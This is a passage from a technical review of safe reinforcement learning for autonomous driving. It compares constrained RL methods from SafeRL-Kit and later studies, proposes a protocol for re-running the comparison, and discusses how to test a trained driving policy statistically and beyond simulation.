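| EPO | 685 ± 3 | 5.44 ± 0.53 | 5.05% |
| Lagrangian | 566 ± 69 | 7.28 ± 3.11 | 27.17% |
| FAC | 632 ± 35 | 7.83 ± 5.23 | 1.07% |
| Safety Layer | 652 ± 11 | 76.30 ± 9.07 | 12.73% |
| Recovery RL | 624 ± 100 | 187.14 ± 96.50 | 15.10% |

The Lagrangian method had about a tenth as many unsafe steps as Safety Layer with the car, but twice Safety Layer's cost rate with the four-legged robot. According to the June text, Safety Layer and Recovery RL still break the car's speed limit about 10 per cent of the time, but with episodes of up to 500 steps, the figures in the table work out to at least 15 and 37 per cent.

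The appendix of the December paper uses the car to test how sensitive USL is to its settings, so the results don't directly support the settings for the four-legged robot.

The PathTracking cost rates are also uncertain by a factor of about two, because they differ between the main comparison and the ablation. Until the code is checked, they aren't reliable as absolute measures of safety.

### A protocol for repeating the comparison

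A team can run a more informative comparison on MetaDrive with moderate effort. The steps below keep SafeRL-Kit's shared design and address its main weaknesses.

1. **Fix the task and publish it.** Record the simulator version, the complete configuration, the maximum trip length and the average number of vehicles. The traffic setting alone is not enough, because MetaDrive's *RL Environments* warns that it has no obvious relationship to the number of vehicles. Remove the collision penalty from the reward for the main test, and add a version of TD3 with a tuned penalty as the baseline.

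2. **Separate penalty from correction.** Train one policy with USL's 20 correction steps and another with none, which makes it EPO. Test each with the correction on and off. This shows whether correction helps a car during training, during driving or both. The instructions for the newer code by Zhang and colleagues list an option for USL but none for EPO, and keep the original driving version in a separate branch. Both policies should come from the same version of the code.

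3. **Give each rival a fair version.** Run Safety Layer once with the binary cost and once with lidar distances. Its model should include the change in distance when the car takes no action. Add a PID-Lagrangian method, which reacts to the size and trend of the violation as well as its accumulated total, and so reduces oscillation. *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses both plain and PID-Lagrangian versions of DDPG and SAC as its baselines. For SafeRL-Kit, the PID version should use TD3 like the other methods.

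4. **Tune every method equally.** Allow each one the same number of trial settings, for example ten, and choose among them on random seeds and maps that the final test doesn't use. For Safety Layer, the search should include the limit. For the Lagrangian methods it should include the multiplier's learning rate and starting value, and for EPO and USL the penalty weight. Publish the settings that failed as well.

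5. **Use at least ten final runs per method.** If the true difference between FAC and USL is 0.19 percentage points and the runs vary as much as they did in SafeRL-Kit, about ten runs each would give roughly an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. A comparison of nine versions with ten runs each needs 90 million steps. At 300 steps per second this is about 83 hours of simulation, not counting network updates or tuning, and several computers can share it.

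6. **Keep the remaining settings equal.** Every method should have the same number of environment steps, network updates and test trips. SafeRL-Kit also offers several ways to draw records from the replay buffer, including one that takes cost into account, so the choice should be the same for all methods. One script should start all the runs. OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms* gives an example that trains 20 algorithms with shared default settings, for ten million steps each.

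7. **Report costs in a form that others can check.** For every test trip, save its length, whether the car arrived, and the number of unsafe steps of each type. Then calculate the cost rate as all unsafe steps divided by all steps. Averaging the rates of separate trips can give a very different result. If one trip has 5 unsafe steps out of 50 and another has none out of 450, the average of the two rates is 5 per cent, but only 1 per cent of all steps were unsafe.

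8. **Compare whole trade-offs.** Train EPO and USL with several penalty weights, and the other constrained methods with several cost limits. Plot completed trips against the share of trips with an unsafe step. One method is clearly better only if it completes more trips at the same level of safety.

9. **Check the limit itself.** In a sample of test states, compare the safety critic's output with the discounted cost that followed. This shows whether the car exceeded its limit because the critic missed the danger or because the policy failed to act on the warning.

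If time is short, the comparison of EPO and USL in step 2 should come first. It needs only 20 training runs, or about 19 hours of simulation at the same speed, and would answer the most important question the published driving results leave open.

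## Testing a trained policy on unseen traffic

To judge whether a particular trained policy is fit to drive, a tester freezes the network's weights, turns off the exploration noise and runs the car on roads and traffic not used in training or tuning. A method's average score over several training runs is not enough to judge a single policy.

### What to measure

The best overall measure is the share of trips that the car completes without a violation, because the completion rate and the violation rate can each be misleading on their own. Keswani and Bhattacharyya (2025), in *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations*, tested policies on recorded traffic in MetaDrive. With CPO, the car reached its destination on 88 per cent of trips and left the road on 16 per cent. These figures add up to 104 per cent, so on at least 4 per cent of trips the car left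 the road but was still counted as reaching its destination.

A car can have a low violation rate because it hardly moves. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework*, trained a policy with a fixed control barrier function at a simulated junction without traffic lights. With this policy, 4.6 per cent of trips ended in a violation, compared with 4.5 per cent for their full method. But the car got stuck on 86 per cent of trips and completed 9 per cent, whereas the full method completed 92 per cent.

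Testers should report collisions per kilometre as well as per trip, because a longer trip gives the car more chances to collide. *Brain-SAD* (Rong, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports that its car avoided a collision on 97.6 per cent of trips through one junction and on 94.0 per cent of trips through six junctions in a row. The longer route had a higher collision rate per trip but a lower rate per junction, at about 1 per cent compared with 2.4 per cent for the single junction.

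Near misses give earlier warning than collisions. A common measure is time to collision, the gap to another vehicle divided by the closing speed. At the single junction, Brain-SAD had the highest success rate of the 15 systems compared, but its median time to collision was only 1.0 second, versus 1.7 seconds for another system with almost the same success rate.

For a policy with a safety layer, the tester also records how often the layer changes an action and by how much. The log should include the number of interventions per kilometre and the largest corrections, because layers that behave very differently can have the same average correction. A layer that trims the throttle by 0.01 on each of a trip's 200 steps has the same average as one that changes full throttle to full braking once during the trip. The small trims may be harmless, but the sudden braking probably prevented a crash.

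### Switching the layer off

The tester runs the same weights on the same simulated scenarios with the safety layer on and then off, to find out whether the policy itself has learned to drive safely. Suppose the car crashes on 2 out of 1,000 trips with the layer on. If it crashes on 5 with the layer off, the policy has learned most of what it needs. If it crashes on 300, the layer is preventing most of the crashes.

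The second result matters because safety layers can fail. If the layer fails on one trip in 10,000 and the car crashes on 30 per cent of those trips, the failures add 3 crashes per 100,000 trips. A team can reduce this rate by making the layer more reliable or by training the policy to rely on it less.

Running the same scenarios with the safety layer on and off lets the tester compare individual trips. Crashes that happen only with the layer off show what the policy hasn't learned, while those that happen only with it on point to a harmful correction, such as steering away from one car into another.

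If the safety layer is off for the whole trip, the car may enter states that the layer always kept it out of during training. This is a hard test, and a real fault may not last that long, so it is worth adding trips on which the layer switches off for a few seconds at a random moment.

When Li, Yu and colleagues removed their barrier filter, violations rose from 4.5 to 10.1 per cent, but they appear to have trained this version without the filter from the start. Like the ablation of USL, this result doesn't show how a policy trained with a filter drives when the filter fails.

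### How many clean trips are enough

Suppose each trip has the same probability p of a collision, independently of the others. The chance of n trips without a collision is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n · ln(1 − p) ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, which gives

p ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 trips without a collision, the true collision rate could still be as high as 0.3 per cent per trip. This upper bound is 3/n, where n is the number of trips, and it rises to about 4.7/n after one collision and 6.3/n after two.

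In *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (2026), Yan, Cui and colleagues report that their car had no collisions in 10 runs of 100 episodes on a simulated three-lane road with ordinary traffic. An episode lasts at most 40 seconds and the car averaged 7.34 m/s, so the whole test covered at most 294 km. A car that crashes once every 98 km on average would have a 5 per cent chance of covering that distance without a collision.

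The trips must also be independent. If a tester runs 50 trips on each of 20 maps, and the outcome depends mostly on the map, the test gives little more information than 20 independent trips. With 20 collision-free trips, the upper bound on the collision rate is 14 per cent. If the developers fix the policy after seeing a collision, they need new scenarios for the next test, because they have used the old ones to tune the policy.

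Human drivers set a much higher standard. According to the US road-safety agency NHTSA, police recorded about 5.9 million crashes in 2022, when vehicles covered about 3.2 trillion miles, or one crash per 540,000 miles (870,000 km). A crash between two cars is counted once, so an individual car is involved somewhat more often. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a policy crashes no more often than human drivers, a tester must run it for three times this distance, or 2.6 million km, without a crash. This is almost 9,000 times the distance in the test by Yan and colleagues.

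Simulating 2.6 million km is feasible. It would take one computer about 67 days at 54 km/h and MetaDrive's top speed of 300 steps per second. The corresponding distance for deaths, which NHTSA put at about 1.3 per 100 million miles, is 370 million km, which would take the same computer 26 years.

The test is also hard to pass. A policy exactly as safe as the average driver would have three crashes on average over 2.6 million km, and would have only a 5 per cent chance of finishing without one. To have an 80 per cent chance of passing, a policy must crash about one-thirteenth as often as the average driver. A team can instead allow a few crashes and drive further, but a policy that is only slightly safer than human drivers always needs a very long test.

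### Different cities and noisy sensors

A simulated distance is convincing only if the policy also copes with traffic unlike its training data. Keswani and Bhattacharyya tested this with recordings from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset and Boston-area scenarios from nuPlan. For each dataset, they trained on 5,000 scenarios and tested on 1,000 others.

The comparison covers five on-policy algorithms, each with and without an extra network that predicts danger. This network outputs a probability distribution over the number of steps until the next violation, up to 60, and the policy receives the distribution along with its normal observation. Colliding or leaving the road incurs a cost of 2 per step.

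The extra network helped in most cases but not reliably. With PPO-Lagrangian on the Waymo data, it raised completed trips from 81 to 90 per cent and cut the cost per trip from 2.03 to 1.54. With the same algorithm on nuPlan, it cut the cost from 1.57 to 1.15, but completed trips fell from 72 to 66 per cent. It more than doubled the cost on nuPlan for two of the other algorithms. Only P3O, which trains with a penalty much as EPO does, improved on both measures in both datasets.

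Keswani and Bhattacharyya describe many of these improvements as statistically significant. Their tests compare outcomes over 1,000 scenarios, which can show that one set of trained policies beats another. With only four training runs per method, it is less certain that retraining would give the same result.

The next table shows what happened when the policies moved to the other dataset. Each cell gives the average over all ten versions.

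| Trained on | Tested on Waymo | Tested on nuPlan |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 85% completed, cost 1.69 | 68% completed, cost 3.25 |
| nuPlan | 72% completed, cost 3.44 | 75% completed, cost 2.60 |

Keswani and Bhattacharyya conclude that training on the more varied Waymo data transfers better. This holds when transferred policies are compared with locally trained ones. Waymo-trained policies came within 7 percentage points of the local ones on nuPlan, while nuPlan-trained policies were 13 points behind on Waymo. But the Waymo-trained policies' completion rates also fell more when they changed datasets, and their cost nearly doubled. P3O with the extra network, which completed the most trips on Waymo, fell from 93 to 56 per cent, so a good score in one city is weak evidence of how a policy will perform in another.

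Sensor noise can be even more harmful. When Keswani and Bhattacharyya added random errors to the lidar readings, the cost of plain CPO rose from about 2 to over 10 at a fairly low noise level. With the extra network, the cost stayed below 3 at every level tested. The errors were independent of each other and followed a bell-shaped distribution, whereas rain or a dirty lens can cause many readings to fail together.

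### Where the 2022 ranking holds

Li, Yu and colleagues provide the most direct check on the SafeRL-Kit results because they trained five of the same safe algorithms for driving. Their car had to cross a junction of four-lane roads, first with a random destination and then with an unprotected left turn through denser traffic than in training. A trip ends at the first violation, so the table reports unsafe trips rather than unsafe steps. RUDC-T is one of two versions of their own method.

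| Algorithm | Completed | Stuck | Violation | Completed, dense left turn | Violation, dense left turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RUDC-T | 92.3% | 3.2% | 4.5% | 86.3% | 7.9% |
| USL | 88.5% | 0.0% | 11.5% | 81.6% | 16.5% |
| Lagrangian | 74.5% | 13.1% | 12.4% | 67.8% | 23.1% |
| FAC | 64.4% | 22.1% | 13.6% | 56.1% | 22.3% |
| Recovery RL | 43.0% | 42.0% | 15.0% | 36.9% | 15.8% |
| SAC, unconstrained | 75.4% | 3.5% | 21.1% | 61.3% | 35.3% |
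| Safety Layer | 77.3% | 0.2% | 22.5% | 63.3% | 36.1% |

As in 2022, USL, FAC and the Lagrangian method were safer than Safety Layer and the unconstrained algorithm. On the random-destination test, the differences among the three safer methods are again too small to rank them, given standard deviations of 1.4 to 3.8 points. However, USL now clearly leads in completed trips, and FAC's car often got stuck.

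Recovery RL's results changed the most. In SafeRL-Kit, it completed the most trips of the safe algorithms but was the least safe. At the junction, it completed the fewest trips of the five algorithms and had the fewest violations in dense traffic. Li, Yu and colleagues blame its rigid switch between two policies.

Safety Layer also did worse than in 2022, when it cut the unconstrained cost rate by about a third. Here it brought no improvement. Li, Yu and colleagues say that its linear model makes it less safe than plain SAC. But the difference is only 1.4 points and the standard deviations are over 10, so the two are indistinguishable.

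The results from Li, Yu and colleagues don't rule out the binary cost as the reason for Safety Layer's weakness. Their cost was graded, but it stayed at zero until the car was within about 3 metres of another vehicle or the road edge. The car averaged 8.9 m/s with Safety Layer, and at that speed it needs about 5 metres to stop, even when braking at 8 m/s², so the cost rose too late for it to stop before a stationary obstacle. They also gave every algorithm a limit of 0.2, which is much looser for Safety Layer's one-step cost than for USL's Q_c.

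RUDC-T's lead over USL has several possible causes. Unlike its rivals, RUDC-T has five critics, trains on the worst quarter of predicted outcomes instead of the average, and corrects actions with a vehicle model. Its filter also relaxes the barrier constraint whenever the critics' uncertainty is below its 95th percentile, which should be most of the time. The usual guarantee of a barrier function doesn't apply on those steps.

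Yan and colleagues found a simple correction method to be far safer than a Lagrangian one. The correction tries the policy's actions in order of estimated value and takes the first that keeps a safe distance. On a two-lane road, the car avoided collisions in 100 per cent of episodes with the correction and 96.9 per cent with the Lagrangian method. The rates were 100 and 57.1 per cent when joining a motorway, and 99.7 and 40.0 per cent when leaving one.

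This reverses the 2022 ranking, in which the Lagrangian method had a lower average cost than Safety Layer, probably because the check uses a braking formula and the exact positions of other vehicles instead of a learned cost. Correction seems to work well when it relies on good predictions, and the quality of those predictions may matter more than the choice between correction and constrained training.

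Yan and colleagues' method chooses among up to 11 networks, each trained on a different set of allowed actions. It had no collisions in any of these three tests, but its main advantage over the simple check was that it completed the task more often. It left the motorway on 80 per cent of attempts, compared with 42 per cent for the simple check.

These "highway" results come from a car limited to 10 m/s (36 km/h), in traffic that started at 5 to 6 m/s. With braking set to 6 m/s², the car can stop in 8 metres from its top speed, but would need 75 metres from 30 m/s.

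The Brain-SAD results are not evidence for or against the ranking, because none of the 14 rival systems comes from SafeRL-Kit. Rong and colleagues also calculated their success rates from the training episodes, in scenes where a turning car appears at the same second every time. At the single junction, Brain-SAD succeeded in 97.56 per cent of trips and the runner-up in 97.29 per cent, a difference of about one trip in 370.

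### What replayed traffic can't test

Recorded traffic tests whether a policy can handle real road layouts and the manoeuvres that real drivers chose. It can't show how those drivers would have responded to the policy's car, so the test counts some collisions that a real driver would have prevented by braking or waiting.

Replay can also hide dangers. If the policy cuts into a gap that is barely large enough, a real driver behind might brake hard and cause a collision further back. This can't happen in replay, because replayed vehicles never brake in response. The tester should therefore check whether the other driver could have avoided each collision, and count any manoeuvre that would have forced someone else to brake hard.

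The further the car departs from the original path, the less realistic the surrounding traffic becomes. This is one reason to keep replayed trips short, but it then takes many trips to cover a long distance. At an average of 130 metres each, 1,000 Waymo scenarios cover only 130 km.

A policy that copied the original driving exactly would still not get a perfect score. When Keswani and Bhattacharyya replayed the human drivers' paths on the Waymo test scenarios, the simulator recorded an average cost of 0.16 and a car off the road in 2 per cent of scenarios. Errors in the converted maps or vehicle outlines are a plausible cause. A tester should replay the human paths first and remove the faulty scenarios.

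Vehicles that react avoid some of these problems, and Keswani and Bhattacharyya say that theirs react. But simulated drivers can yield too readily. At Li, Yu and colleagues' junction, the simulated drivers predict movements two seconds ahead and yield according to right of way. A policy can learn to push in front of such drivers because they always give way.

In tests by Yan and colleagues, a car that had no collisions in ordinary three-lane traffic crashed in 13.4 per cent of episodes when some neighbouring vehicles forced their way into its lane. A useful test set therefore includes replayed drivers, drivers who react and some who refuse to yield, with results reported separately for each.

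### From the simulator to a real car

None of the four studies reports a test on a real car. Yan and colleagues came closest, having ten people drive the same simulated roads on a moving platform with a virtual-reality headset. This allows a comparison with human drivers, but the learned policy still drove only in simulation, where it received the exact position and speed of every nearby vehicle.

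A real car has to estimate these from its sensors, and the lidar experiment suggests that small errors can badly affect a policy. Errors in the simulated physics matter too, as Sue and colleagues found with their silicone limb.

Computing time can also be a problem. Li, Yu and colleagues' method took 22 milliseconds per decision on average and less than 60 at worst, but it ran on a powerful desktop graphics card. Keswani and Bhattacharyya's danger predictor took 52 milliseconds, which they call minimal. At ten decisions per second, it uses about half of the time available for each decision before the policy starts.

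A team can begin real-world testing by installing the policy and the safety layer in a car that a person drives, and recording what each would have done. Like replay, this can't show the consequences of the policy's actions, but it uses real sensors and real traffic. If the layer corrected 1 per cent of actions in simulation but would have corrected 10 per cent on the road, the simulation differs from the road in a way that matters, and the team can't rely on the simulated collision rate until it finds out why.
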